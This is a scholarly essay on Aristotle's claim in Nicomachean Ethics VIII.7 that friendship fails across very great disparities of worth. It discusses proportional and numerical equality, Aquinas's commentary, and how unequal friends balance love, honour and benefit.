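# Aristotle's claim that friendship fails across very great disparities of worth

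## What Aristotle means by friendship

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, a treatise of the fourth century BCE on how to live well, the Greek philosopher Aristotle holds that people of unequal worth can be friends if each is loved in proportion to their worth. He adds in Book 8, chapter 7, that friendship becomes impossible when one is as far above the other as a god is above a human.

"Worth" (*axia*) here means what a person merits on account of virtue, usefulness, position or some other good. People have it in different degrees, unlike the equal moral status that modern ethics gives everybody. "Friendship" translates *philia*, which covers far more than the English word. Leontsini (2012), in *The Motive of Society*, quotes John Cooper's list of what it includes: the ties of parents, children, siblings and spouses, the bond between fellow citizens, certain business relationships, and common membership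 in religious clubs, social clubs and political parties. In the first chapter of *Book 8*, Aristotle applies the word to parents and their offspring, and he sees the same feeling among birds and most other animals. He also finds it between members of one nation, and thinks a traveller can see that every human being is in some way a friend to every other. He says lawgivers care about it more than about justice, because it holds cities together.

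Scholars dispute how much affection *philia* implies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, the related verb *philein* sometimes means "like" or "love", but *philia* can also involve very little feeling. Many scholars have gone further and treated it as a relation of mutual obligation, like kinship, in which affection is optional. Konstan (2008), in *Aristotle on Love and Friendship*, rejects that reading. He takes Aristotle to mean a bond that people choose and feel, and he distinguishes two senses of the noun, one close to "love" and the other reserved for the affection that friends return to each other. On either view, a bond can fall well short of intimacy and still count as *philia*, so Aristotle is denying more than intimacy in his claim about gods.

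### Goodwill that both sides return and know of

Aristotle builds his definition in the second chapter of Book 8, starting from what people love. They love what seems to them good, pleasant or useful, and they love the useful only because it leads to something good or pleasant. People can love wine for these reasons too, but Aristotle says this is not friendship, because wine cannot love the drinker back and the drinker does not wish the wine well. He thinks it would be ridiculous to do so. At most, the drinker wants the wine to keep so that he can have it himself, whereas one wishes a friend good for the friend's own sake.

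Aristotle calls this wish goodwill (*eunoia*). Friendship requires that goodwill be mutual and that each person know of the other's goodwill. He adds the second condition because people often feel goodwill towards those they have never met but judge to be good or useful, and one of these strangers might happen to feel the same in return. Aristotle does not see how anyone could call them friends when neither knows how the other feels.

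According to Leontsini, two people are friends if they know each other, have goodwill for each other's sake, feel affection for each other, and recognise that the goodwill and the affection are mutual. The mention of affection comes from other passages, and it matters because goodwill alone involves little. In Book 9 Aristotle compares goodwill to what spectators feel for competitors in a contest. It arises suddenly, and the spectators share the competitors' wishes but would not do anything with them. He calls it a beginning of friendship. Kim, in *Is Aristotelian Friendship Disinterested?*, concludes from the same passage that goodwill gives nobody a reason to act on another's behalf, and likens it to a mere lack of ill will. That may understate goodwill a little, since a spectator does want the runner to win. But Kim is right that a person can have plenty of goodwill for someone with whom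 he shares nothing.

### Use, pleasure and character

Aristotle distinguishes three kinds of friendship because people love on three grounds. In a friendship of use, each loves the other for some advantage. His example is host and guest, a standing relation between Greeks of different cities. In a friendship of pleasure, each loves the other for the enjoyment he brings. Aristotle remarks that people like the ready-witted because they find them pleasant, not for their character. In a friendship of character, two good people come to know each other well, and each loves the other for his good character.

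For Aristotle, only friendship of character is complete (many translators say "perfect"). In W. D. Ross's translation of Books VIII and IX, he calls friendships of use and pleasure "incidental" because each friend loves the other only as a source of some benefit or pleasure. A man who values his host for the lodging would value anyone else who provided it just as much, and the friendship ends when the advantage does. Friendships of pleasure are no more stable. The young, who live by feeling, make and drop friends quickly, and Aristotle says they can fall in and out of love within a single day. Goodness endures, so a friendship based on it lasts as long as the friends stay good.

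Complete friendship also contains what the lesser kinds offer. Good people are useful to each other, and they enjoy each other's company, because each takes pleasure in good actions and the other's actions are like his own. They are also hard to turn against each other, since neither will readily believe slander about a man he has tested for years. Such friendships are rare because good people are few and trust takes time. Aristotle quotes a proverb that people cannot know each other until they have "eaten salt together".

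Commentators disagree about how far the lesser friendships meet the definition. They differ, for example, on whether business partners have goodwill, if that means wishing someone good for that person's own sake. Cooper thinks they do, and Leontsini agrees that all three kinds of friendship involve some concern, however loose, for the other's good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the opposite view. Aristotle leaves room for Cooper's view when he gives the definition, but afterwards he writes as though only friends of character benefit each other for the other's sake, and he describes the friend of use as a friend of the profit. Both readings have textual support. The second fits the later chapters better, though it implies that Aristotle uses the word "friend" rather loosely for most of the people he applies it to.

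Kim distinguishes wishing someone good "for his sake" from loving him "for himself", which many discussions blur. The wish is directed at the person, while loving him "for himself" means, in Aristotle's usage, loving him for his virtue. A friend who turns wicked is still the same man, but he has lost what his friend loved in him. Because the two phrases sound alike in English, readers can easily take the second to mean devotion to the irreplaceable individual, which Aristotle never mentions.

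### Living together, and being equal

Aristotle says in the fifth chapter that nothing is so characteristic of friends as living together, by which he means conversation and shared activity more than sharing a house. Friends who are asleep or in different places remain friends without doing what friends do, just as a virtuous man who is asleep still has his virtue without exercising it. But a long absence seems to make them forget the friendship itself. In his view, people who approve of each other but never spend time together are well disposed to each other rather than friends.

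The shared life limits both who can be friends with whom and how many friends a person can have. Nobody can spend his days with someone whose company is painful, which is why Aristotle thinks sour-tempered people make few friends. He even says that no one could continuously put up with the Good itself if it were painful to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person living in a city full of perfectly virtuous citizens could still have only a handful of complete friends, because such friendships require so much time together.

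At the end of the same chapter Aristotle cites a saying that friendship is equality. In complete friendship, the friends are alike in virtue, and each gets from the other the same as he gives, or something like it. Lesser friendships can also be equal, whether the friends give each other the same thing, as when two witty people amuse each other, or trade different things, such as pleasure for usefulness. Aristotle thinks friendships of the second kind are less stable. In his example, an older lover enjoys the sight of a youth, and the youth enjoys the lover's attentions. When the youth's looks fade, the lover's pleasure goes, the attentions stop, and the friendship often ends. Some of these friendships last because the two have grown fond of each other's characters.

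The saying creates a difficulty, because many relationships that Greeks called *philia* are plainly unequal. Aristotle discusses these in the seventh chapter as friendships of superiority, in which one party stands above the other. His examples are father and son, older and younger people generally, husband and wife, and ruler and subject. Inequality can occur in friendships based on use, pleasure or character, since one friend may be better or more useful than the other, so superiority is not a fourth ground of love.

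These relationships differ from one another, and the two people in each also have different kinds of friendship for each other. A father's friendship for his son differs from the son's for his father, because the two have different virtues and tasks and love each other for different reasons. So neither gets the same from the other, and neither should seek it. Children owe something to their parents for bringing them into the world, and parents owe their children something different. When each side gives what it should, Aristotle says, the friendship will be lasting and excellent. Part of what they owe each other is love, and the better person should receive more of it than he gives.

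A friendship can be lasting and excellent without being complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Aristotle holds that a friendship between people at very different stages of moral development, such as a parent and a small child, remains imperfect even where each loves the other's good character. Friends in the fullest sense gladly spend their days in shared activities, and people who are far apart in moral development can share less of that close company. Friendships based on usefulness have a different fault, which is that their members trust each other little and quarrel often.

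Aristotle's examples also show whom he ranked above whom. He places husband over wife and ruler over subject without arguing for either. This ranking was ordinary in his society, and it is also basic to his ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks that all free males are born with the potential to become virtuous and practically wise, which leaves out women and slaves. Modern readers will reject the ranking, but that does not refute what he says about unequal friends, since people still differ in knowledge, power, wealth and goodness.

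### The three works and how to cite them

Three surviving works on ethics by Aristotle or his school discuss friendship. The fullest account is in Books VIII and IX of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The *Eudemian Ethics* covers much the same ground, and most scholars think it is the earlier of the two. Crisp, in *Aristotle*, dates the Nicomachean version to perhaps 330 BC, but notes that the order and relative merit of the two are disputed. The two works share three books, but not those on friendship, so each gives its own account.

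The third work, the *Magna Moralia* ("Great Ethics"), is shorter than the other two, and Aristotle may not have written it. In *Understanding the Magna Moralia*, Karamanolis and Hirschi, who are preparing a new edition, find its style unlike Aristotle's but its content close to his ethics, especially the *Eudemian Ethics*. For now, they lean towards a later author from his school, the Peripatetics. *Energeia in the Magna Moralia* (Wolt, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion from the author's use of *energeia* ("activity"), a technical term Aristotle apparently coined, but reports that scholars have no clear consensus. Until they do, a remark found only in the *Magna Moralia* is safer as evidence of what Aristotle's followers thought than of what he thought himself.

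Crisp describes even Aristotle's undisputed works as lecture notes that other people turned into treatises, which partly explains why Aristotle can make a large claim in a few lines and leave out steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Textual Transmission of the Aristotelian Corpus*, the chapter divisions date from Renaissance editions and sometimes interrupt his train of thought.

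Scholars cite Aristotle by the page numbers of Immanuel Bekker's 1831 edition of the Greek text, which modern editions and translations print in the margin. Each of Bekker's pages has two columns, a and b, so 1158b33 means page 1158, second column, line 33. In a translation the line is only approximate, because English word order differs from Greek. The seventh chapter of Book VIII runs from 1158b11 to 1159a12, about forty lines. Aristotle introduces the "great interval", the distance beyond which two people are no longer friends, at 1158b33.

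## The argument of Nicomachean Ethics VIII.7

Aristotle opens the chapter with friendships between unequals and arrives, at 1159a5, at a distance across which friendship is impossible. On the way he compares friendship with justice, and his claim about the gods is tied to that comparison. With two unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some friendships join a superior and an inferior, such as a father and a son.
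2. Equality belongs to friendship.
3. When each party receives love in proportion to worth, a kind of equality arises between unequals.
4. In justice, proportional equality is primary and numerical equality is secondary. In friendship, numerical equality is primary and proportional equality is secondary.
5. So love in proportion to worth can make up for some lack of numerical equality between friends, but it cannot replace numerical equality altogether.
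6. Across a great interval in virtue, vice, wealth or anything else, numerical equality is altogether lacking.
7. Therefore people separated by a great interval are not friends, and nobody can be friends with someone as far off as a god.

Aristotle states premises 1 to 3 between 1158b11 and 1158b28, and premise 4 in the next five lines. The conclusion takes up the rest. Premises 5 and 6 are not in the text, but without something like them premise 4 would have no bearing on the gods. Premise 4 rules out friendship with a god, which premises 1 to 3 alone would suggest is possible. If love in proportion to worth makes unequals equal, a human being could love a god enormously, accept very little love in return, and so be the god's friend.

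### Proportional and numerical equality

Aristotle brings in justice because he thinks that friendship and justice concern the same things and exist between the same people, as he says in the ninth chapter of *Book 8*. Fellow voyagers and fellow soldiers, for example, call each other friends, and both friendship and justice between them extend as far as their association does. *Aristotle’s Nicomachean Ethics on the sameness of friendship and justice* (2022) goes further, arguing that the question of what justice towards another person requires is no different from the question of what friendship requires. If friendship and justice are this close, one would expect the same kind of equality to come first in both, so it is surprising that Aristotle denies this in premise 4.

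It may also seem odd that justice should put any sort of "equality" in unequal shares. The Greek word *ison* means "fair" as well as "equal", and F. H. Peters adds "fair" in brackets at this point in his translation of *Book 8*. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics* V.3, relies on the same double meaning. He reasons that an unjust act is an unequal one, that between too much and too little there is a middle, and that this middle is the equal. When people divide something up, such as money or honours, the right amount for each depends on who they are. A division therefore has at least four terms, two people and two shares, and it is just when

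A : B = A's share : B's share

where A and B on the left stand for the worth of the two people. Suppose that two partners pay for a trading voyage, one putting in three times as much as the other, and that the voyage earns 8 coins. If worth here means the size of the contribution, the ratio is 3 to 1, and the just shares are 6 coins and 2. Numerical equality would give them 4 each, which would wrong the partner who paid more. Aristotle knows that people disagree about what should count as worth. Democrats point to free birth, oligarchs to wealth or good family, and aristocrats to virtue. But he thinks they all accept the formula.

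Aristotle calls numerical equality secondary in justice because it still has a place there, in the correction of wrongs, which he discusses in the next chapter of Book V. A judge makes a thief return the same amount whether a good man robbed a bad one or a bad man robbed a good one, because the judge considers the size of the loss and ignores the worth of the people.

The formula for just shares works at any ratio. If one partner had contributed 799 times as much as the other, the lesser contributor's just share of the 8 coins would be a hundredth of a coin. That payment is tiny but still just, and the two are still partners.

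Aristotle treats equality in quantity as primary in friendship, whereas in justice he gives priority to equality in proportion to worth. In the standard case of friendship, to which he returns at the end of the sixth chapter, each friend gives as much as he gets. If the two are also equal in worth, the ratio between them is 1 to 1, and both kinds of equality prescribe the same shares. The prescribed shares differ only when one friend is better than the other. A just distributor then follows the new ratio, but for friends any ratio other than 1 to 1 is a departure from the standard case, and loving in proportion to worth is a remedy for it.

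In chapter 6, the equality that matters is between what friends give each other. The great interval in chapter 7 is in virtue or wealth, which are things friends have or are, and Aristotle does not explain the move from one to the other. A link is easy to find for friendships of character, because such friends love each other for their goodness and so can rightly love each other equally only if they are about equally good. The link is looser in friendships of use, since a rich man and a poor man might do each other services of the same value. The unstated premise 6, that a distance between people implies a lack of numerical equality, is therefore more secure for friends of character than for the others.

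### How the great interval serves as evidence

Aristotle introduces the great interval with the words "this becomes clear", offering it as evidence that friendship puts numerical equality first. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas reads him this way in his commentary on Book VIII, calling the interval an "indication" of this priority.

The numbered argument above reverses Aristotle's order of proof, since he infers the ordering from the failure of friendship. He would be arguing in a circle if he used each to prove the other. A more charitable reading is that he takes some failures as agreed, because nobody in his audience thought a labourer could be friends with a king, and infers the ordering because it would explain them.

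The inference has some force. If friendship put proportion first, as the distribution of profits does, any two people could be friends, however far apart, as long as their affection matched their worth. The labourer would love the king a great deal, and the king would love him very slightly in return, so that the labourer would be like the partner who receives a hundredth of a coin. Their friendship would be faint and lopsided, but it would exist, whereas Aristotle observes that they have none. If he is right, friendship must require something besides proportion.

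It is less clear that the missing element is numerical equality. A great distance might end a friendship in another way, such as by keeping the two friends from spending time together, and Aristotle does not rule this out here. He also concedes that nobody can say exactly where the limit is, and that a friendship can survive the loss of much. His evidence therefore comes from extreme cases and does not settle whether friendship fails at moderate disparities.

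### Gods, kings, and the best or wisest

He gives three such cases and says the gods are the most obvious, because they surpass human beings most decisively in all good things. Aquinas identifies them as "separated substances", beings without bodies, which Aristotle calls gods "according to pagan custom". Taken alone, the example is hard to use as evidence about distance, because a god differs from a human being in kind as well as in degree, and the difference in kind might be what prevents friendship.

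The example of kings avoids this problem, since a king is human. Aristotle says that people far beneath kings do not claim to be their friends either. But kings usually have power, wealth and rank together, so it is hard to tell which of these creates the distance. The best or wisest men may have none of these, yet Aristotle says that people of no account do not claim their friendship either. Together, the two examples make it more plausible that distance itself is the obstacle, whichever good creates it.

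Aristotle's wording suggests that a great gap in a single respect may be enough to prevent friendship. He describes the gap as one in virtue or vice or wealth or anything else, and in this chapter he says only of the gods that they excel in everything. The Greek text, *Ἠθικὰ Νικομάχεια*, also has "or" in the phrase "the best or wisest". Peters translates it "the best and wisest in the state", which hides the "or" and adds a reference to the state that is not in the Greek.

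Two other passages make the single-respect reading less certain. Aristotle says in the tenth chapter that nobody is a king unless he is self-sufficient and superior in all good things. If he has such kings in mind in the seventh chapter as well, they resemble the gods more than they first seem to. In the eighth chapter he says that friendships of use arise especially between opposites, such as a poor man and a rich man or an ignorant man and a learned one, because each wants what he lacks and gives something else in return. So a difference in wealth or knowledge can be the reason two people become friends. The single-respect reading is still possible, because a *great* interval is presumably much wider than the ordinary gap between a rich man and a poor one. But Aristotle never describes two people who cannot be friends because of a difference in wealth alone.

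In chapter 11, Aristotle describes a king's friendship towards his subjects, which consists in doing them good, as a shepherd looks after his sheep. It is not obvious how this fits with his remark in chapter 7 that people far beneath kings do not even claim to be their friends. In chapter 7 he may be thinking only of the lowest subjects, or he may mean personal friendship there and a civic bond in chapter 11. The word *philia* covers both kinds of relationship, and he does not say which he intends.

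### Whether the inferior do not expect, or do not deserve

Translators differ over Aristotle's remark about what inferiors claim. In the version of *Book 8* based on Ross's translation, people separated by a great interval "do not even expect" to be friends, and neither do people far below kings. Peters also writes "expect" for the general case, but says that those who are greatly inferior to kings "do not claim their friendship". The Greek verb in both places is *axiousin*. Scaife ATLAS's *ἀξιόω*, an entry from the standard Greek–English lexicon of Liddell, Scott and Jones, gives "expect", "think fit", "think one has a right to" and "make a claim" among its meanings. So a translator could also write that the inferior "do not feel entitled" to be friends.

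These renderings differ in meaning. A labourer who does not expect to be the king's friend is predicting that he won't be, though he may think he would deserve the friendship. If he does not feel entitled to it, he has judged his own merit, but he might still get the friendship if the king happened to like him. If he does not claim it, he does not put himself forward, whether from modesty, fear or lack of interest.

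The Greek supports the reading about merit. The verb comes from *axios*, "worthy", and is related to *axia*, Aristotle's word for worth. He uses words from this root six times in about ten lines, three times in the phrase "according to worth", twice as the verb, and once when he describes the people who do not claim to be friends with the best or wisest as, literally, "worthy of nothing". Elsewhere in Book VIII he uses the same verb for claims that may or may not be justified. In the eighth chapter, he says that lovers look ridiculous when they claim to be loved as much as they love although there is nothing lovable about them. In the fourteenth, each party to an unequal friendship claims the larger share, and he thinks that each is right in a way. Aquinas also takes the remark to be about what is fitting, explaining that people do not consider it "suitable" to maintain a friendship with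 someone so different from themselves.

The choice affects how much the remark proves. If inferiors merely do not expect friendship, that might be because kings are proud or busy, and nothing would follow about equality. If they think they are not entitled to it, they recognise a condition that they fail to meet. Even this does not prove that such a friendship is impossible, because people sometimes receive what they do not deserve. Aristotle's main evidence has to be the flat statement before the remark, that people so far apart are not friends, and what inferiors feel entitled to can only support it.

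If the people "worthy of nothing" literally have no worth, proportion alone would explain their case, because the formula from Book V gives no share to someone without worth. The example would then be no evidence about numerical equality. Peters translates the phrase as "people of no consideration", treating it as an ordinary expression for people of low standing. That seems the better reading, and it makes the example more useful to Aristotle, since people with a little worth could claim a little love if proportion came first.

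Translators also differ on whether the two people were ever friends. The version based on Ross's has "if there is a great interval", which could describe people who have always been far apart. Peters has "where there comes to be a great distance", which suggests that the gap opens between existing friends. The Greek verb (*genētai*) and the words "no longer" fit Peters's rendering well, but the examples don't, since nobody starts out as a god's friend and later grows distant from him. Aristotle probably means to cover both situations, and the puzzle he raises next, about wishing that a friend become a god, concerns a gap that opens after the friendship has begun.

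### Aquinas on equality as a starting point

Aristotle never explains why friendship and justice should rank the two equalities differently. Aquinas tries to, in sections 1631 and 1632 of his commentary. In justice, he says, one first judges people's excellence by proportion and then makes an exchange according to equality. In friendship one must first consider the equality between the two people, and only then give each what suits his excellence. His reason is that friendship is a union, which widely separated people cannot form, so friends "must approach equality". Friendship therefore has to start from equality, whereas justice starts from unequal things and its goal is to make them equal.

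This explains the extreme cases. A judge can settle a dispute between a king and a beggar even though they are unequal, because he needs only to give each his due. But such a settlement doesn't help two people who want to be friends if they are too unequal to form a union.

But the explanation seems to rule out too much. A father and his young son are not equal, yet Aristotle begins the chapter by saying that they can be friends. If friendship had to start from equality, theirs could never begin. Aristotle also treats equality in such friendships as a result, saying that it "arises" when love follows worth. In the eighth chapter he adds that unequals can best be friends in this way, because it would equalise them. For a father and son, then, equality looks more like a goal, as Aquinas says it is in justice, than a starting point.

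Aquinas could answer that friends need only *approach* equality. A father and son may be near enough to equal for a friendship to start, and proportional affection can then supply the remaining equality, while a human and a god are too far apart. This is probably the best version of his view, but it is hard to reconcile with his next sentence, which says that friendship uses an equality "already uniformly established". A father and son, unlike two equally good men, have no such equality.

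One could also take "primary" to mean the central case of friendship rather than what comes first in time. Friendship in the fullest sense would be between equals, and unequal relationships would count as friendships because they resemble it, with love in proportion to worth replacing love in equal amounts. This reading avoids the problem of how a friendship between father and son begins, but it does not explain why friendship stops at some distance, as Aristotle says it does. Resemblance fades gradually, so one would expect friendships only to grow fainter as the gap widens. Aristotle therefore needs some minimum, and Aquinas at least offers one in the idea of a union that people too far apart cannot form. The two readings are compatible, and the chapter makes most sense if both are right: equals are the central case, and unequals can be friends if they are near enough for proportion to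 make up the difference.

### The same ordering in politics

The *Eudemian Ethics* supports the "central case" reading, as Arum explains in *Aristotle on Political Friendship and Equality* (2023). Aristotle there compares friendship with the word "medical". A scalpel, a diagnosis and a discussion can all be medical, but only because each relates to the art of medicine. In the same way, he thinks, people call various relationships friendships because of their connection with one primary kind. Arum takes this to be the friendship of people who are equal in virtue, and calls their equality "arithmetic", or numerical. Aristotle even adjusts his vocabulary to fit, saying that unequals can have a friendship (*philia*) but that only equals are friends (*philoi*).

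Aristotle is less strict in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. In VIII.13 he calls unequal people "friends" as well as equal ones, and says that a better person can make friends with a worse one. Unequals are friends here without qualification, at least until the gap between them becomes great.

Arum is mainly interested in political friendship, the bond between fellow citizens. In the *Eudemian Ethics* Aristotle bases this too on numerical equality. Citizens take turns at ruling and share the benefits and burdens equally, and the ruler does not hand out benefits "like a god". Malcolm Schofield and Michael Pakaluk find this so egalitarian that they doubt whether Aristotle wrote the work. Arum replies that Aristotle says much the same in the *Nicomachean Ethics* and the *Politics*. In Book VIII, chapters 10 and 11, of the *Ethics*, Aristotle compares the citizens of a timocracy, where men with a certain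 amount of property share power, to brothers. He says there is little friendship in a tyranny and more in a democracy, because equals have much in common. In the *Politics* he warns that a city divided between rich and poor becomes a city of masters and slaves, which is as far as possible from friendship, and he recommends a strong middle class. Arum points out that Aristotle is still not an egalitarian in the modern sense, since this equality holds among citizens and leaves out the labouring poor.

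Aristotle's comparison with brothers includes a small parallel to his claim about great disparities. He says that brothers are equals except in age, and that if they are very far apart in age, their friendship is no longer brotherly. Here a wide gap changes the kind of friendship without ending it.

Arum acknowledges some exceptions. At the start of Book IX, Aristotle illustrates proportion with political friendship, in which a shoemaker receives something of corresponding value for his shoes, and a weaver for his cloth. In the *Eudemian Ethics* he says that disputes between unequal partners, such as a king and a harpist, should be settled proportionately. Arum regards these as cases of political friendship in a looser sense, which seems fair, because a primary case allows for others.

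Kingship fits less easily. Aristotle ranks it as the best constitution and timocracy as the worst of the three sound ones, so he does not rank constitutions by how equal their citizens are. Arum notes his view in the *Politics* that a king who treated his subjects as equals would undermine his own title to rule. Chapter 11 of Book VIII is a bigger problem for premise 4. There Aristotle says that what is just between king and subject, or father and son, depends on worth, and so does their friendship. In a timocracy he bases both justice and friendship on equality, and under a tyrant he finds little of either. Friendship and justice therefore follow the same pattern throughout the chapter. Arum's evidence makes it likely that Aristotle consistently regarded equals as friends in the fullest sense. But the chapter, which contains his longest comparison of justice and friendship, does not support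 the other half of premise 4, that justice and friendship rank the two equalities in opposite orders.

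## Loving in proportion to worth

Aristotle sets out his remedy for inequality between friends, love in proportion to worth, in two sentences of *Book 8*, chapter 7 (1158b23–28). The friend who is better, more useful or superior in some other respect should receive more love than he gives. Aristotle calls the result "a kind of equality".

H. Rackham, whose translation has "equality in a sense", says in a note that the affection is proportionate to the benefits received. This reading fits friendships of use, in which the friends' worth to each other is what they provide. It is too narrow for friendships of character, because a good man has worth whether or not he has done his friend any favours. Aristotle also mentions "the better" separately from "the more useful".

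### A ratio of three to one

Aristotle gives no figures for love. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one friend has a worth of 3 and the other a worth of 1. For love, the formula for just shares becomes

worth of the better : worth of the other = love the better receives : love the other receives

Suppose one friend has three units of worth and the other has one. If the better friend gives one unit of love, he should receive three. Each then gets one unit of love per unit of worth, and in that sense they are treated equally. If each gave the other two units, the better friend would get only two thirds of a unit per unit of worth, while the other would get two.

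Between two friends, the love one receives is the love the other gives. So when each is loved in proportion to his worth, a friend with a third of the other's worth gives three times as much love as the other does. His greater love makes up for his lesser worth, since multiplying each friend's worth by the love he gives produces the same number for both (3 × 1 and 1 × 3).

The rule fixes the ratio of the friends' love, not the amounts. Thirty units against ten would satisfy it as well as three against one, so unequal friends may be devoted to each other or only mildly attached. The inferior can also break the rule by loving too much. If he gave five units and got one back, he would be treating his friend as five times his better, which would be as much a violation as giving two.

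Friends can disagree about the ratio itself. In Aristotle's *Eudemian Ethics*, which Anthony Kenny translated in 2011, lovers fall out because one doesn't realise that a different degree of passion is proportionate for the other. Aristotle also expects disputes where one friend is only slightly superior. People see their own merits from close up and other people's from a distance, so their own look larger. Friends whose worth is 3 and 1 can probably agree on who should love more, but if their worth is 11 and 10, each may think he is the 11. Aristotle says that a small difference sometimes doesn't matter, as when weighing timber rather than gold.

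The formula is harder to apply when each friend is superior in a different respect. In chapter 6 Aristotle says that a good man does not become the friend of someone more powerful unless that person also surpasses him in virtue. Aquinas, in his commentary on Book VIII, explains that otherwise the good man would have to defer to the other's power, and the powerful man to the other's goodness. He adds that powerful people usually think their power makes them better, and seldom defer to the virtuous. The formula requires a single measure of each person's worth, and Aristotle does not say how to combine goodness and power into one.

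### How loving more can make friends equal

Dividing a profit fairly does not make the partners equal. A partner who receives 6 of 8 coins is still the larger investor afterwards. Fortier (1971), in *Aristotle on Social Friendships*, takes this to be a basic difference between justice and friendship: justice keeps people's shares in proportion to their worth, whereas the aim of friendship is to make the people themselves equal.

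Chapter 7 of Book 8 does not explain how love could make unequal friends equal, but chapter 8 does. Aristotle says there that friendship consists more in loving than in being loved, and that people praise those who love their friends. He infers that loving is the characteristic virtue of friends. Someone with little wisdom or money can still excel at loving, and Aristotle concludes that this is how unequals can best be friends (1159a33–b2).

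Aquinas gives a reason for putting loving before being loved. Friendship is a settled disposition, such dispositions lead to activity, and loving is an activity, whereas being loved happens to a person. He says that a friend who has less goodness, or less of some other excellence, must love that much more, and that the abundance of his love makes up for his condition. Saint-Andre (2024), in *Walking with Aristotle*, also traces equality to the activity of loving, which he contrasts with the love people owe a parent because of the parent's role. The contrast seems too sharp, because the rule in chapter 7 still determines how much love is right, and part of what a parent deserves comes from being a parent.

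Translations differ on how Aristotle says unequals can be friends. The version of Book 8 based on Ross's translation has "by loving", which might suggest that any amount of love is enough and that more is better. The version printed with Aquinas's commentary has "in this way", referring to the previous sentence, which is about loving friends in proportion to their worth. The second translation is closer to the Greek and agrees better with chapter 7.

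Even so, the inferior does not overcome his other shortcomings by loving more. A pupil does not learn more geometry, for example, by being devoted to his teacher. The two become equal only as friends, because one contributes more knowledge and the other more love, which may be why Aristotle speaks of "a kind of" equality.

### Honour for the superior, gain for the needy

Friends exchange other things besides love, and in chapter 14 of *Book 8* Aristotle turns to honour and material help. He begins with two friends who each claim the larger share. The better man claims it because he is better, and the more useful man because he contributes more. They compare friendship to a commercial partnership, and complain that without such a return they would be performing a public service. The needy man replies that good friends help those in need, and asks what use a powerful friend is if he gives him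 nothing.

Aristotle thinks the superior friend and the needy one are both right to claim more, though not more of the same thing. The superior should receive more honour, which is the prize of virtue and of doing good, and the needy man more gain. He says cities do the same, since nobody can expect to get both rich and honoured at public expense, and nobody puts up with the smaller share of everything. They honour a man who spends his own money on the public and pay a man who wants wages.

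So love and honour go mainly to the superior, and material benefits mainly to the inferior. The *Eudemian Ethics* describes the bargaining in terms of ratios. With the same illustrative figures, the superior has a worth of 3 and wants three units of service from the inferior for each one he gives. If he can't have that, he wants at least as much as he gives. The inferior also wants three units for each one he gives. On the inferior's terms, the superior gives three units and gets back one, which Aristotle says looks like charity. Honour has to make up the difference, so it must be worth at least two units to the superior.

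Honour can repay a superior only if he values it highly enough. In Book 9 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which Rackham translated in 1934, Aristotle tells of a man who promised a harper more pay the better he played. The next morning the man refused to pay, saying he had already given the harper the pleasure of expecting a reward. Aristotle says this would have been fair if both had wanted pleasure, but the harper wanted money. A benefactor who needs practical help and gets only compliments has the same complaint.

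Unequal friends also have no agreed rate of exchange. Aristotle says in the *Eudemian Ethics* that knowledge and things have no common measure, which is why teachers and pupils quarrel over payment. For friends who have done each other services without fixing a price, he proposes in Book 9 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the recipient should set the value, based on what the service seemed worth to him before he received it. He reports that the sophist Protagoras let his pupils decide what his lessons were worth. This is a sensible way to settle debts, but it leaves a benefactor dependent on the honesty of the person he has helped. Pangle (2009), in *Quarrels, Conflicting Claims, and Dissolutions*, considers it unresolved how most unequal friendships could ever be balanced to everyone's satisfaction. Aristotle's examples give her doubt some support, because honour and gain can compensate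 both parties but nothing guarantees that both will think the compensation sufficient.

Honour can't take the place of love either. Aristotle says in chapter 8 that most people want to be loved because it seems close to being honoured. But people enjoy being loved for its own sake, whereas they enjoy honour for what it promises or confirms. A superior who received great respect but no affection would get a return for his help without gaining a friend.

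### What children can repay

Parents and children owe each other different things, so neither should expect to get back the same thing they give. Aquinas gives the example of reverence, which a son shows his father but should not ask for in return. If the two tried to exchange equal amounts of the same thing, as equal friends do, they would neglect their different tasks.

In Book 9, Aristotle says that children should support their parents before anyone else, and that it is nobler to provide for them than to preserve oneself. Children also owe their parents honour, as people owe it to the gods, but the honour has to suit the person. A father and a mother should receive different kinds, and neither should get the kind that belongs to a great philosopher or general.

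But no amount of support or honour equals the gift of life. If a child owed three units in return and could give only two, he could never repay the debt in full. In F. H. Peters's translation of Book 8, Aristotle answers that friendship "exacts what is possible rather than what is due". He applies this to the honour people owe to gods and parents, whom nobody can fully repay, and says that people think well of anyone who serves them as far as he can. In Book 9 he puts teachers of philosophy in the same position, since neither money nor honour could match what they have given.

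Aristotle says in the *Eudemian Ethics* that a god is content with the sacrifices people are able to make, but a seller or moneylender is not satisfied to hear that someone cannot pay more. Friends can accept a smaller return because they care about the intention behind it. This loosens the rule of proportion considerably. If the inferior has done what he can, a friend should not complain that his return falls short of the ratio.

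Aristotle concludes that a son may not disown his father, because the son is always in his father's debt and a debtor has to pay, but a father may disown his son, because a creditor can cancel a debt. Aristotle expects fathers to do this hardly ever unless the son is very wicked, since they have a natural affection for their sons and would not want to reject their help.

The comparison with a debt is doubtful. In the preceding chapter Aristotle advises people who are offered a benefit to consider who is offering it and on what terms, so that they can decline it. Aquinas adds that they should consider whether they could repay it. A newborn can do none of this. Children may still owe their parents a great deal, but not as borrowers do. A creditor's freedom to cancel a loan is therefore weak support for a father's right to disown his son.

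### Whether anyone can measure love or produce it on demand

One could object that the rule is impossible to follow, because love has no units and people can't make themselves feel a prescribed amount. Aristotle recognizes at least part of this difficulty. He says in Book 9 that people have devised money as a common measure for shoes and cloth, but he names no such measure for affection.

In the next chapter, discussing what people owe to fathers, benefactors and comrades, Aristotle says that statements about emotions and actions can only be as definite as their subject allows. That is a reasonable reply to the demand for units. Friends do not need a number to see that one of them has long taken the other for granted. The rule can guide them if they can tell more from less, and at a ratio like 3 to 1 they usually can. But then the figures mean little beyond "a good deal more", and friends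 who disagree about whether they are giving enough cannot settle it by calculation.

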